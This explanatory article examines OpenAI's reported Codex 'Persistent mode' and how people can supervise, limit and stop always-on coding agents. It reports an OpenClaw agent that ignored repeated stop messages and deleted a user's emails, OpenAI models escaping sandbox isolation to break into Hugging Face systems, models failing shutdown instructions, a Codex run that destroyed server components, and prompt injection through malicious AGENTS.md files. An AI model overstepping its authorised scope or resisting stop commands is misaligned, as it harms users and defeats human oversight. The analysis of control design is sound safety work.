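# Oversight and control of OpenAI's Persistent mode for Codex

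## What was reported about Codex in August 2026

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a language model joined to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Programmers use it to fix bugs, write tests and make changes they would otherwise make by hand. A user types an instruction, and the agent works for minutes or hours, reports back and waits for another instruction.

In late August 2026, the magazine WIRED found code for an unannounced Codex setting called Persistent mode. In this mode, Codex would keep working after finishing the user's request, without waiting for another. It would pick its own follow-up tasks and send the user unprompted messages until the user put it to sleep. Nobody outside OpenAI had used the setting, but the discovery drew plenty of comment because it raises practical questions about how a person stops such an agent, how far its actions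 reach, what it costs to leave running, and whether anyone still supervises it.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a program called a harness, which runs the commands the model requests and sends back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's own account of the software, illustrates this cycle with a small job. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness sends the model this request, along with general instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text it has already sent, and queries the model again. The model can then use the file's contents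 to request an edit, and perhaps another command to check the edit. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a closing message telling the user that the diagram has been added.

A turn is the work from the user's request to the closing message. It can be very short or include hundreds of tool calls. When it ends, control returns to the user. In Bolin's example, the user then starts a second turn by complaining that the diagram lacks a bike shed.

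That pause for the user is a design choice, since a timer could start the next turn just as well as a person. A turn that starts without a new request from the user begins with a wake-up, and wake-ups distinguish a persistent agent from an ordinary one.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers measure usage in tokens. A model's context is everything it rereads at a given step: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the files it has opened and the session history. Codex resends all of this with each query, so the context grows with every command and every turn. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for one query, including the model's output. Once a session passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step that Bolin calls compaction. An agent that runs for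 days would therefore reread a long history at every step and eventually work from a condensed version of it.

Two controls limit what Codex can do on the user's computer. The sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before it acts. According to *Sandbox*, a page of OpenAI's product documentation, Codex can proceed without asking inside the sandbox, and the approval policy governs what happens when a task needs to go beyond it.

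Codex's default settings on a user's own machine are fairly restrictive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands start with no network access and can write only to the workspace, meaning the current project folder and some temporary directories. Codex would normally run the project's tests without asking, but it would ask for approval before downloading a package from the internet. Users can loosen both the sandbox, which ranges from read-only to full access, and the approval policy, which can be set so that Codex never asks. With full access and no approval prompts, neither control restrains the agent. Users can also route approval requests to an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or refuses them in the user's place.

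### The report of 27 August

OpenAI develops Codex CLI, the command-line version of the agent, in a public code repository, so outsiders can read changes before the company announces them. WIRED published its findings from that repository on 27 August 2026. *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), posted the same day on the technology discussion site Slashdot, reproduces a long extract from WIRED's report.

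The most visible finding was a new option called Persistent in the menu where Codex users choose a "reasoning effort", which sets how much computing power, time and text the model may use to think before it answers. The option's description was "Continue working until put to sleep". The existing modes stop after a few minutes or hours, even if the task is incomplete. WIRED judged that Persistent was probably one of OpenAI's most computationally intensive settings.

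Persistent is an odd fit among the menu's other levels, which set how hard the model thinks about a request, because it sets whether the agent keeps working after it has dealt with the request. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a close reading of the published code, takes the placement as a sign that OpenAI regards persistence as a way of using computing power and not as a separate feature. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the menu was there to let users limit the agent's consumption overnight. That reading fits the ordinary levels better than it fits Persistent, which removes the agent's usual stopping point.

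WIRED also found a file named "proactivity" that instructs the model not to treat a finished answer as the end of its work, and to look for follow-up tasks. The agent can pursue these tasks across sessions and use past interactions and "knowledge of the user" to choose among them. It has a tool for messaging the user unasked, which it is supposed to use sparingly.

Under the rules in the same file, persistent mode does not expand what the agent may do, and the user must first approve any change outside their own system. WIRED read this as an attempt to contain the danger of a persistent agent, which seems right but incomplete. The model receives these rules as text and can fail to follow them, whereas software outside the model enforces a sandbox's limits regardless of what the model does. Several commentators treated written rules and sandboxes as the same kind of safeguard.

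OpenAI's programmers had placed the file in the shared core of Codex, not in the part specific to the terminal. The harness that Bolin describes underlies all the Codex products, including the cloud version and the extension for code editors, so instructions in the core could serve any of them. WIRED inferred from this that OpenAI intended proactivity for more than the command line. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, notes that new features usually appear in the command-line tool before they reach the Codex desktop app and ChatGPT Work, another of OpenAI's agent products. Shared code makes a feature easy to extend to other products, but it does not show that anyone had decided to do so.

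The feature was not ready. Daniel Vaughan, in *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, linked it to early test builds of version 0.151.0 that had begun to circulate around the time of the report; the stable release, 0.150.1, had no such mode. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, which appeared a week after WIRED's story, reported that the menu could display the entry while requests to OpenAI's servers still marked the setting as disabled. None of the commentators had watched Codex run in Persistent mode, so their claims about how it would behave were predictions based on its instructions and the record of other agents.

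### OpenAI's response

Coverage differed on whether OpenAI had commented. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros*, reported that the company had confirmed it was testing the feature and had no plans to launch it soon. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the discovery but had not received a reply before publishing.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the test to WIRED, and Gizmodo made a separate enquiry. The other outlets that reported a confirmed test were relying on WIRED's account, so their articles add no further evidence. The spokesperson's on-the-record statement is still decent evidence that the test existed.

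凤凰网科技 gives the fullest account of what OpenAI told WIRED, including the spokesperson's confirmation and a statement from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's core products. Sottiaux described OpenAI's culture as very bottom-up and the open repository as something like a shared playground where staff explore many different ideas. By that description, a feature's presence in the code does not mean it will become a product.

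Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sounded more committed, speaking in interviews, podcasts and private meetings with investors of turning ChatGPT into a proactive agent that is always on. On David Senra's podcast, he said that AI was still basically one kind of product, in which a person has to ask for something, and suggested that it should eventually offer things unasked. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because only a small share of ChatGPT's users were using its most advanced models and the company hoped more proactive products would raise the number.

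Competition also gave OpenAI a reason to offer Persistent mode. In Gizmodo's view, the company was falling behind, because an always-on assistant called OpenClaw had drawn interest to the idea, Microsoft had announced a similar agent earlier in the year, and Meta was reportedly working on one called Hatch. Some Codex users also complained that the agent sometimes shut off before finishing the job.

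Miranda concluded from this that OpenAI was clear the feature would launch eventually, which goes further than what the spokesperson said. Altman's remarks show an ambition for always-on agents in general, but leave open whether this Codex setting would ever ship. OpenAI acted on that broader ambition on 29 September 2026, when it released dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT.

### What commentators worried about

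Commentators repeatedly raised the cost of the mode. Gizmodo imagined an agent using an enormous number of tokens overnight. On Slashdot, one reader called the mode a "permanent revenue machine" that made sense for OpenAI but not for users. Another compared it to gym memberships that are hard to cancel, and suspected that it would also help OpenAI pad its usage figures. Vaughan thought the idea was promising but warned that a session would keep using tokens for an indefinite period, and advised developers to set explicit budget caps before relying on it.

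Other concerns were about what the agent might do unsupervised. Gizmodo recalled an always-on agent that had deleted a person's entire inbox overnight. It also doubted the value of work the agent assigns itself, since that depends on how well the agent predicts what should come next.

*OpenAI quiere un Codex que no para nunca* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, linked Persistent mode to a recent security incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing internal tests of their hacking ability in July 2026 got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and published its full technical report on 26 August, one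 day before WIRED's story.

TIC's en la Web argued that OpenAI was now testing in Codex exactly the behaviour behind that incident, and that safeguards had existed then too, until a model got around them. The argument relies partly on the word "persistent". OpenAI used it to describe models that would not give up on seemingly impossible tasks, while Persistent mode's new feature is that the agent looks for more to do after completing a task. The two behaviours could easily occur together, but the shared name does not show that they have the same cause. The article also asked who would audit what the agent remembers about a user's code and deployment credentials, and who would pay when the agent worked on something the user had never requested. Those questions do not depend on the comparison.

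Vaughan raised a more specific danger: a software project could give an agent malicious instructions. A project can include a file called AGENTS.md, which holds instructions for any agent that opens it. If a persistent agent copied a malicious project from the internet and obeyed that file, a stranger could add follow-up tasks to the agent's to-do list, and the agent might carry them out with no user present. Version 0.150.0 of Codex CLI had just blocked this by ignoring such instructions in projects that the user has not marked as trusted.

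## The instructions written for Persistent mode

The proactivity instructions are ordinary text that Codex would send to the model with the rest of its context whenever Persistent mode was on. 新智元's *OpenAI把Codex做成「永动机」！内部代码曝光* (2026), from a Chinese outlet that covers AI, places them in the public repository in a file named persistent_mode.md, among the templates in Codex's shared core. A template here is a block of text that the harness inserts into the model's instructions when a setting calls for it. WIRED mentioned a file named "proactivity", but the line it described appears in 新智元's report directly above the path to persistent_mode.md, so the two files are probably the same text.

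*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the template in more detail. It quotes a few phrases and paraphrases the rest, so readers get the sense of most rules but not their exact wording.

The harness starts the model running again by sending it another query. Commentators call this the moment the agent "wakes up". The instructions are a text file, so they cannot start the model themselves. They specify what it should do when the harness sends a query and the user has not asked for anything new.

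### From a finished task to the next wake-up

In the template, a wake-up is when the system has "sampled again", where sampling means drawing output from a model. If this happens after a task is complete and no new request has come in, the model should look for useful follow-up work. According to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, the mode adds no dedicated virtual machine and no daemon, which is a program that runs permanently in the background. Codex would go through the same loop as before, in short bursts with sleep between them, so the model would be idle for much of the time even though the arrangement as a whole is "always on".

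Before each sleep, the model has to record the goal, the recent status, the criteria for counting the work as complete, and the time of the next check. These notes let it resume the work even if it no longer has the original conversation in its context, which can happen after an hour's sleep because Codex condenses long histories.

The list has no entry for the scope of what the user has authorised. The article adds this as a fifth entry when it recommends the same practice to developers who run other agents, which seems wise. Suppose a user mentions early in a session that the agent should leave the payment code alone. The goal has its own entry in the note and would survive a shortened history, but the restriction would survive only if the model happened to include it in the note or the summary happened to keep it.

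The model also chooses when to check next. The template's suggested interval for active work that should finish soon is one to three minutes, and the model is supposed to wait longer when progress slows. At the suggested rate, an agent would wake 20 to 60 times an hour, mostly to find that nothing had changed. Under the template, the model should therefore avoid repeated checks when it can wait another way, such as through a completion notice from a build service or a Codex feature that waits for a result.

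When the model wakes, it checks the current state of the work and acts if something needs doing. Otherwise, it goes back to sleep and should not message the user, because under the template, a timer going off is not a reason to do so.

A separate rule bars the model from ending a task early on its own initiative when the user has asked for ongoing monitoring. The likely reason is that monitoring has no natural end. A user who asks Codex to watch a server for errors wants it to keep watching after the first quiet hour, but a model that habitually wraps up its work might treat that hour as success. The drawback is that the task keeps using tokens until the user or some outside limit ends it.

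The model's permission covers what the user has already authorised, and the instructions state that "Persistence does not broaden that scope." The model must stop and ask before changing anything external that falls outside it. For example, a user who asks for one bug fix and leaves the agent on overnight has not agreed to any other work it might find.

### A reconstructed example

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* opens with a scenario that combines these rules. The scenario is a reconstruction of how an agent following the template would behave, not a record of observed Codex behavior.

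A user asks Codex to fix a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Codex traces the failures to a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. It patches the code, runs the tests on the user's machine and reports that they pass. An ordinary session would then stop and wait for the user.

But the change still has to pass continuous integration (CI), a service that rebuilds the project on a server and runs checks on it when somebody submits a change. So the agent writes itself a note with the goal (confirm that the fix passes CI), the current status (the build has just started), the condition for finishing (every check passes), and the time of the next look (in two minutes).

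At the first wake-up, the build is still running. The agent changes nothing, sends nothing and goes back to sleep. At the second, the build has failed. The agent does not alert the user yet. It fetches and reads the logs, then concludes that an unstable network in the test cluster, not its own change, caused the failure. It records this diagnosis, sets a later time for the next check and goes back to sleep.

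At a later wake-up, every check has passed. The agent now tells the user that the fix has been merged into the project's main copy and that the build passes. It also reports two identical risks in the same file and asks whether it should deal with them too, leaving them untouched in the meantime.

The scenario is a fair illustration of the rules, but it leaves out who submitted the change to the shared repository, who later merged it, and on what authority. CI could test the change only after someone had submitted it. Submitting and merging both alter things outside the user's own machine, so if the request to fix a test did not cover them, the agent should have stopped to ask before the first wake-up.

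The diagnosis is also uncertain. The user complained about a test that fails some of the time, and an unfixed flaky test can fail in one build and pass in a later one. "Every check is green" is therefore a weak criterion, and a careful engineer would run the test many times before calling it fixed. The template requires the model to write down its completion criteria, but a model that picks a poor criterion will meet it and honestly report success, even if the test is still flaky.

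### Comparison with scheduled tasks and goal mode

Codex already had two released features that could have watched that build. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* suggests sorting all such background agents by who decides when the agent next runs and who decides what it does.

With scheduled tasks, the user decides when the agent wakes and what it does. OpenAI's *Automations*, a page of the Codex documentation, describes recurring wake-ups attached to an existing conversation, at intervals of minutes or on a daily or weekly schedule. A user could ask Codex to check the build every two minutes and report the result. The agent would then do the same job at each interval, regardless of how the build was going. This is predictable, but some of the checks would be wasted if the build took an hour.

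The division is not strict. According to the same page, skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for Codex, can also create or change scheduled tasks. The page gives the example of a skill that sets up a recurring check on a proposed code change and addresses new comments from reviewers. In that case the user chose the skill but may not have specified a schedule.

In Goal mode, by contrast, the user sets the end point and the model chooses each step towards it. The user types /goal followed by a result, and Codex keeps starting new turns until it achieves that result or reaches a limit. OpenAI's guide to the feature gives the example of bringing a slow checkout page's response time below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests while correctness tests keep passing. Codex might run a benchmark, change some code and run the benchmark again. If the response time has fallen only to 135 milliseconds,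 it tries something else.

In goal mode, the harness controls when the next turn starts, although *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* credits the pace to the agent. According to the guide, when a turn ends, Codex starts another if the goal is still active and within its budget, no other work is pending, and the user has not typed anything in the meantime. If a turn that started this way includes no tool call, Codex does not start another one automatically, which prevents the model from repeatedly producing text without acting.

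These conditions suit work where there is always something to try next, but they work poorly when the agent has to wait. An agent in goal mode watching an hour-long build could query the build server repeatedly or run a command that only waits. If it replied that the build was still running, the automatic turns would stop.

In Persistent mode, the model would decide when to make its next check and, once it had finished what the user asked for, choose its own follow-up work within the authorised scope. The user could still put it to sleep. According to the article, no earlier system had this combination. The article contrasts it with LoopX, an open-source project, and Google's Gemini Managed Agents, where conventional code handles the timing and order of tasks and the model only carries out the task it receives.

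The instructions give the least guidance on choosing follow-up work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a paper on Google's research site, sorts coding agents into reactive, scheduled and situation-aware ones, and argues that proactive agents should be judged on how well they decide what matters next, on what evidence, and whether to bring it up. The rules reported from OpenAI's template deal mostly with timing, messages and permission. They offer little guidance on what matters next beyond the word "useful" and a pointer to past interactions and knowledge of the user. That may be unavoidable in instructions meant for every kind of project, but it leaves the choice of follow-up work, the most novel part of the mode, to the model's judgement.

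### Written rules and enforced limits

The limits on Persistent mode are either written rules, which work only if the model follows them, or enforced limits, which software outside the model applies. Everything in the proactivity instructions is a written rule, including the sentence on permission. The enforced limits come from elsewhere in Codex or from OpenAI's servers.

| Limit | Kind | If the model does otherwise |
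|---|---|---|
| Record the goal, status, completion criteria and next check before sleeping | Written rule | The next turn may start without information it needs |
| Check every one to three minutes, and less often when little changes | Written rule | The agent checks too often, or notices a problem late |
| Send no message merely because a timer went off | Written rule | The user gets messages that contain no news |
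| Do not end a monitoring task early | Written rule | The monitoring stops, perhaps without the user noticing |
| Ask before making external changes beyond what the user authorised | Written rule | The change goes ahead unless an enforced limit also blocks it |
| Sandbox | Enforced limit, which the user can loosen | The operating system blocks the command |
| Approval policy | Enforced limit, which the user can switch off | Codex holds the action until it has approval |
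| OpenAI's servers not accepting the setting (early September 2026) | Enforced limit | The mode does not run |

The written rules and the software controls overlap only partly, as the reconstructed example shows. With Codex's default settings, a command that contacted the build server would need network access, so Codex would ask for approval before running it, and the software would back up the written rule. The two similar risks, however, were in a file inside the project folder, which the sandbox would have let the agent edit, so the agent asked first only because of how the model interpreted its instructions.

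The instructions can also be read differently. The requirement to stop and ask applies to external changes, and a file on the user's own machine is not obviously external. The general sentence about scope does seem to cover this case, since the user asked the model to fix one test. But the template also includes an instruction to look for useful follow-up work, and fixing two more copies of a bug the model has just repaired is a clear example. The text therefore gives some support both to asking about the other copies and to fixing them without asking.

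*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, by Daniel Vaughan, does not distinguish between the two kinds. It lists, among the constraints documented in the code, that the sandbox, the approval policy and the folders open to the agent stay the same. This may well be true, and nobody has reported that the mode changes those settings. But the sentence about scope is poor evidence for it, because that sentence is an instruction to the model about how to behave. A programmer could loosen the sandbox for Persistent mode without changing that instruction.

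Goal mode has more enforcement built in. According to OpenAI's guide, the model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it, or change its status when the budget runs out. Goal mode still relies partly on written rules. Codex instructs the model to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results, before it declares the goal met, and a model can make that comparison badly. However, a goal with a budget stops getting new turns when the budget runs out, regardless of how the model judges its progress. The published account of Persistent mode's instructions includes no equivalent limit.

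### The setting's status and the sleep signal

The published code shows that OpenAI had written these instructions and added a menu entry for the mode. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* found that, in early September, the backend that answers Codex's queries had still not enabled the setting.

Several descriptions of the mode's inner workings are guesses. Vaughan supposes that a main session splits off a copy of itself for each follow-up task and that the copies report back through "codex queue", a command that lets one session send a message to another. Codex version 0.149.0 introduced the command, and a separate feature could already branch a session's history, but this does not show that Persistent mode uses either. The close reading of the template describes a simpler design, a single loop that wakes, checks and sleeps.

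Vaughan also guessed at how a user would put the agent to sleep. Version 0.150.0 of Codex had added an Interrupt hook, which lets developers run their own action when a user interrupts the agent. He suggested that in a persistent session, this hook would in practice become the sleep signal. When the user interrupted, the agent would save its state, and the session would stay suspended until the user reopened it or another session sent it a message.

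Goal mode gives the guess some support, because an interruption there pauses the goal. But Vaughan's article is less definite than the guess suggests. It lists an explicit sleep mechanism among the things users retain, citing Gizmodo, which had written only that the agent would work until a user actively put it to sleep. Vaughan's summary then lists the interface for sleeping and waking among the main pieces still missing.

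The larger difficulty is that "sleep" has two meanings here. The agent's own sleep between checks ends when the next check is due, while the sleep in the menu entry is supposed to last until the user decides otherwise. The Interrupt hook runs when a user interrupts an active turn, but an agent that checks a build every few minutes could spend most of its time between turns, when there is nothing to interrupt. Even an interrupt during a turn would end only that turn if the next wake-up stayed scheduled. To keep such an agent asleep until the user decides otherwise, Codex would also have to cancel the pending wake-ups.

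## Stopping an agent that does not stop by itself

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, while she was telling it to stop. This is almost certainly the deleted inbox Gizmodo mentioned in its article on Persistent mode, since the site had covered the incident at the time in *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*. The agent was OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose popularity had set off the race for always-on agents. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and had given it access to her email.

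According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had asked the agent only to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. It had done so for weeks on a small "toy" inbox that she used for testing, but on her real inbox it started trashing messages in bulk. She typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", according to HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day*, but the agent carried on. Ahmed (2026) reported in Fortune's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. She stopped it there by killing its processes.

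Yue blamed compaction, the condensing of a long session history. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* attributes the compaction to the amount of data in the real inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that, by her account, the agent lost the instruction to seek approval during compaction. This is her inference, but it fits the facts well. A test inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have revealed the fault, however many weeks she used it.

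Afterwards, the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise gave little assurance, because it was only text in the context and a later compaction could drop it too.

Accounts of the damage differ. Gizmodo wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, HackerNoon put the loss at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database says only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. All three rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. Gizmodo later described the inbox as deleted "overnight", which suggests that nobody was watching, but Yue saw the deletions happen and objected during the same session.

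Her approval rule and her three stop messages were all text for the model to read. A typed message can fail because the harness holds it back until the model has finished its current work, or because the model reads it and continues anyway. Screenshots of ignored messages fit either explanation. Killing the processes did not depend on how the model responded, because without the harness nothing could carry out the model's requests.

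### What "stop" can mean

Yue could end everything at once because the harness ran on a single computer she could reach. An agent with background commands, scheduled wake-ups and helpers is harder to stop because a control that halts one of these may leave the others running.

The most immediate way to stop Codex is to interrupt its current turn. Typing a message is less certain to work, because the Codex app has separate buttons to "steer" the agent, which cuts into its current reply, and to "queue" a message, which waits until the agent has finished. If a user queues the word "stop", the agent may therefore complete the action they wanted to prevent.

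Even the direct controls have had faults. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notes, lists two relevant fixes from mid-November. Version 0.168.0 fixed a problem that sometimes kept steering messages from reaching a running turn, for example when the user had just switched back to a long-running chat. Version 0.169.0 fixed delayed aborts that interrupted a later turn. A late abort is mostly a nuisance when a person starts every turn, but if the agent starts its own turns, the abort could miss the harmful turn and interrupt a harmless check a few minutes later.

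Interrupting a turn may also leave a command running. If the user interrupts Codex during a long upload, the model stops requesting new commands, but the upload is a separate process on the computer and ends only if the harness ends it too. OpenAI's guide to Goal mode says that an interruption pauses the goal, but neither the guide nor the reported instructions for Persistent mode cover what happens to commands already running. Those instructions also encourage the model to wait for results by means other than repeated checks, so a command that is just waiting could easily be running when the user puts the agent to sleep.

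Goal mode has the clearest controls over future turns. The user can type /goal pause to suspend the goal, /goal resume to continue it, or /goal clear to remove it. A pause apparently lets the current turn finish but keeps the next one from starting, whereas an interrupt stops both. It is unclear from accounts of Persistent mode's code whether its sleep command would cancel wake-ups already scheduled.

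Quitting the Codex app may not stop an agent for good, because recent versions can resume interrupted chats when the app is reopened. After an update on 31 October 2026, a user who reopened the app after a quit or crash could choose between "Resume" and "Keep paused" for interrupted chats on their own computer. From 10 November, the app resumed eligible chats automatically if they had been active in the past 24 hours and belonged to the same ChatGPT account. This is convenient after a crash, but someone who quits the app in a hurry because the agent is doing damage could restart the work by reopening the app to see what happened. The October version was safer in this respect because it let the user choose first.

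Subagents raise a similar problem. Codex can start them to work on parts of a task in separate threads (a thread is one conversation with its history). According to OpenAI's guide, a goal belongs to a single thread, so pausing it may not stop subagents in other threads. In advance, users can switch off the tools that create subagents. Since early November they have also had a command center that lists their agents, which would at least help them find any still running. If Daniel Vaughan was right that Persistent mode would copy the main session for each follow-up task, the sleep command would have to reach every copy.

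Another way to stop an agent is to take away its credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach other services. It can then keep running without being able to do much harm. For tasks in OpenAI's cloud, setup scripts can use the secrets a user has configured, but Codex removes them before the agent starts work. On a user's own computer, the user would normally have to revoke a key at the service that issued it, which can be done from any device. Yue might have been able to use her phone to remove OpenClaw's access in her email account's settings, though that depends on how she had connected it.

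None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done. Email services often keep trashed messages for a while, and programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files, but a sent message can't be taken back, and a merged change may already have reached a company's customers. The user also has to find out what needs reversing. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California who discussed Yue's case at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, called for an audit of the whole "agent train", which Ahmed describes as an end-to-end account of what went wrong and who was responsible. Codex keeps a searchable transcript of each session. The notes that the Persistent mode instructions require before each sleep would be less useful here, since they record where the work stands and when to look again rather than each action.

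### The background process in Codex CLI

People who use command-line programs generally expect a program to end when they close its window. In October 2026, the Codex user Yihua-Liu-1997 complained in *CLI*, issue 48195 in Codex's public repository, that this was no longer so because version 0.157.0 started a "persistent, self-updating background daemon" by default. The user wanted OpenAI to keep the daemon off unless people turned it on, or at least to ask once before starting it.

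An anonymous Japanese news account, technews (2026), gives the fullest summary of the complaint in *Codex CLI が勝手に立ち上がる背景 daemon をめぐって、ユーザーが「待って」と言った理由*. Just opening an interactive session started the daemon, which kept running after the user closed the window, until the user typed a stop command or restarted the computer. It ran from its own copy of the software, about 374 megabytes, separate from the one the user had installed. A second process, the updater, checked for new versions five minutes after launch and every hour from then on. It installed any new version it found and restarted the daemon, which could kill a turn in progress. Another user had reported that the updater gave active turns 60 seconds before ending them by force.

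The stop command ended the daemon but left the updater running. The user worked around this by disabling the automatic start, stopping the daemon, killing the updater by name and deleting the extra copy of the software. These details come from one user's description of one machine, but other users reported the same problem, including on Windows, and some confirmed that turning off the setting fixed it. One compared the behaviour to malware, which technews thought excessive but understandable.

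technews mentions no written reply from OpenAI. It does note that the issue's record later showed a code change that appeared to address the complaint. In early November the command that Releasebot lists for opening the new command center was "codex agents --no-daemon", so the daemon had apparently not disappeared from the product.

The complaint is easy to confuse with the worry about Persistent mode, because both involve something that keeps running. The daemon is a form of Codex's app server, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes as the interface behind products such as the VS Code editor extension. The server handles sign-in, conversation history, approvals and the stream of events from the agent. It can sit idle for days without querying the model, and while it does, no agent is working and nobody is paying for tokens. The daemon's presence is not evidence that OpenAI had switched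 on Persistent mode, which by the close reading of the template needs no daemon of its own.

The dispute still matters for stopping because, if the harness runs in a background process, closing the window may only disconnect the user from an agent that keeps working. Yihua-Liu-1997 sensibly proposed that the daemon exit when the last window connected to it closes. People working at a terminal could then expect, as before, that closing the window would stop the agent. But someone who wants to supervise an agent from a phone needs a process that stays up to receive instructions, and Yue would have welcomed a dependable one. Yihua-Liu-1997 accepted that a shared daemon might make sense for remote control and for the desktop app.

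### Whether a sleep command is enough

Persistent mode's menu description, "Continue working until put to sleep", makes the user responsible for ending the work. This works if the user notices a problem in time and can reach the control, and if software outside the model carries out the command to stop.

Noticing in time is the hardest of these for a mode meant to run unattended. Yue was paying attention and still lost many emails, because an agent can delete messages much faster than a person can read about it, and a Persistent mode user might be asleep. At the template's suggested pace for active work, an agent left alone for eight hours would wake between 160 and 480 times. Most of those checks would presumably be harmless, but the user would hear only about those the model judged worth reporting. An agent that has misunderstood its task may see nothing to report, so silence overnight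 would be weak evidence that all was well.

How easily a user can reach the stop control depends on where the harness runs. Yue's working control was in another room, and a programmer who leaves Codex running on an office computer could be an hour away. An agent in the cloud continues after the user closes their laptop, and there is no machine the user can go to, so they depend entirely on the provider's stop button. A remote control also depends on its connection. OpenAI's late October release improved how the command-line tool handles the quit command offline, when the user's screen can easily differ from the agent's actual state.

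The last requirement depends partly on how the sleep command is designed. If "sleep" is a message asking the model to wind down, it is a written rule and can fail as Yue's messages did. Some models have also failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests. If the harness instead stops querying the model and cancels its pending wake-ups, the model's cooperation does not matter. The pause in Goal mode already works largely this way. OpenAI could build Persistent mode's sleep command on the same machinery, and it would be surprising if it did not. But the published instructions do not show which design it used, since that kind of control would be elsewhere in the code.

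Even a well-built sleep command only helps if the user notices a problem, so a persistent agent also needs a way to stop without the user. Goal mode does this with a budget. When a goal reaches its limit, Codex is supposed to stop substantive work, even if it has not met the objective, then summarise its progress and any obstacles and suggest the next useful step. A persistent agent could have a similar limit on time, for example by going to sleep at eight each morning unless its user had renewed its permission to continue. The user would then lose at most one night's work to an unnoticed mistake, though OpenClaw did its damage in far less than a night.

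## How far the agent's actions can reach

In November 2026, a Codex user, lasertiger, reported that asking the agent to reboot a server had led to more than $10,000 in damage. The agent also "ran random scripts", lasertiger wrote in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, issue 59060 in Codex's public repository. Systemd starts and supervises nearly everything else on most Linux machines, and containers are the sealed packages in which many servers run their applications. A reboot normally takes one short command and leaves both intact.

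Both the account and the cost figure come from one user, and the case did not involve Persistent mode. The user was running Codex CLI 0.166.0 with GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, an ordinary level in the menu where WIRED had found the Persistent option. The case is still relevant because the request was small and clear, and a persistent agent would start with the same powers.

How much the case counts against Codex's safeguards depends on the permissions in force. Systemd's files are outside any normal project folder, so with default settings Codex should have asked before running a command that changed them. If the account is accurate, the user may have loosened the settings, a person or an automatic reviewer may have approved the commands, or the sandbox may have failed. Only a sandbox failure would be a fault in the enforced limits, and the report's title doesn't show which of these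 happened.

### How the sandbox and the approval policy combine

Without a sandbox, Codex runs with the permissions of the person running it, as OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. On a laptop, those permissions cover the user's documents and saved passwords. On a server where the user is an administrator, they also cover systemd. With the sandbox, the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions. Every program the command starts inherits them, so a script can't get around the limits by launching a second script.

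OpenAI's product documentation, *Codex*, listed three sandbox modes in March 2026: read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access. In read-only mode, Codex can read files and answer questions. Workspace-write also lets it change files and run commands in the project folder, with the network off unless the user turns it on. Danger-full-access removes the file and network limits. Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, where a programmer can go back to earlier versions, and read-only for other folders.

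Some folders inside the project stay read-only even in workspace-write mode, including .git, which holds the project's saved history, and .codex, which holds the agent's settings. If the agent deleted every project file it could, the history should therefore survive, and the programmer would lose only the work not yet saved to it.

The approval policy is a separate setting. With "on-request", the default, Codex asks when a task needs to go beyond the sandbox. With "untrusted", it asks before running anything except commands it recognises as safe read operations. With "never", it doesn't ask at all, and the effect depends on the sandbox. An agent in read-only mode that never asks is very tightly restricted, because a blocked command fails and nobody can approve it.

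Suppose Codex is working on a server and concludes that old container data is filling the disk. It requests a command to delete the folder where the machine stores its containers, which is outside the project. The settings then decide what happens:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never | The deletion fails |
| Workspace-write | On-request | Codex asks the user, and the deletion waits for an answer |
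| Workspace-write | Never | The deletion fails |
| Full access | Never | The deletion runs immediately |

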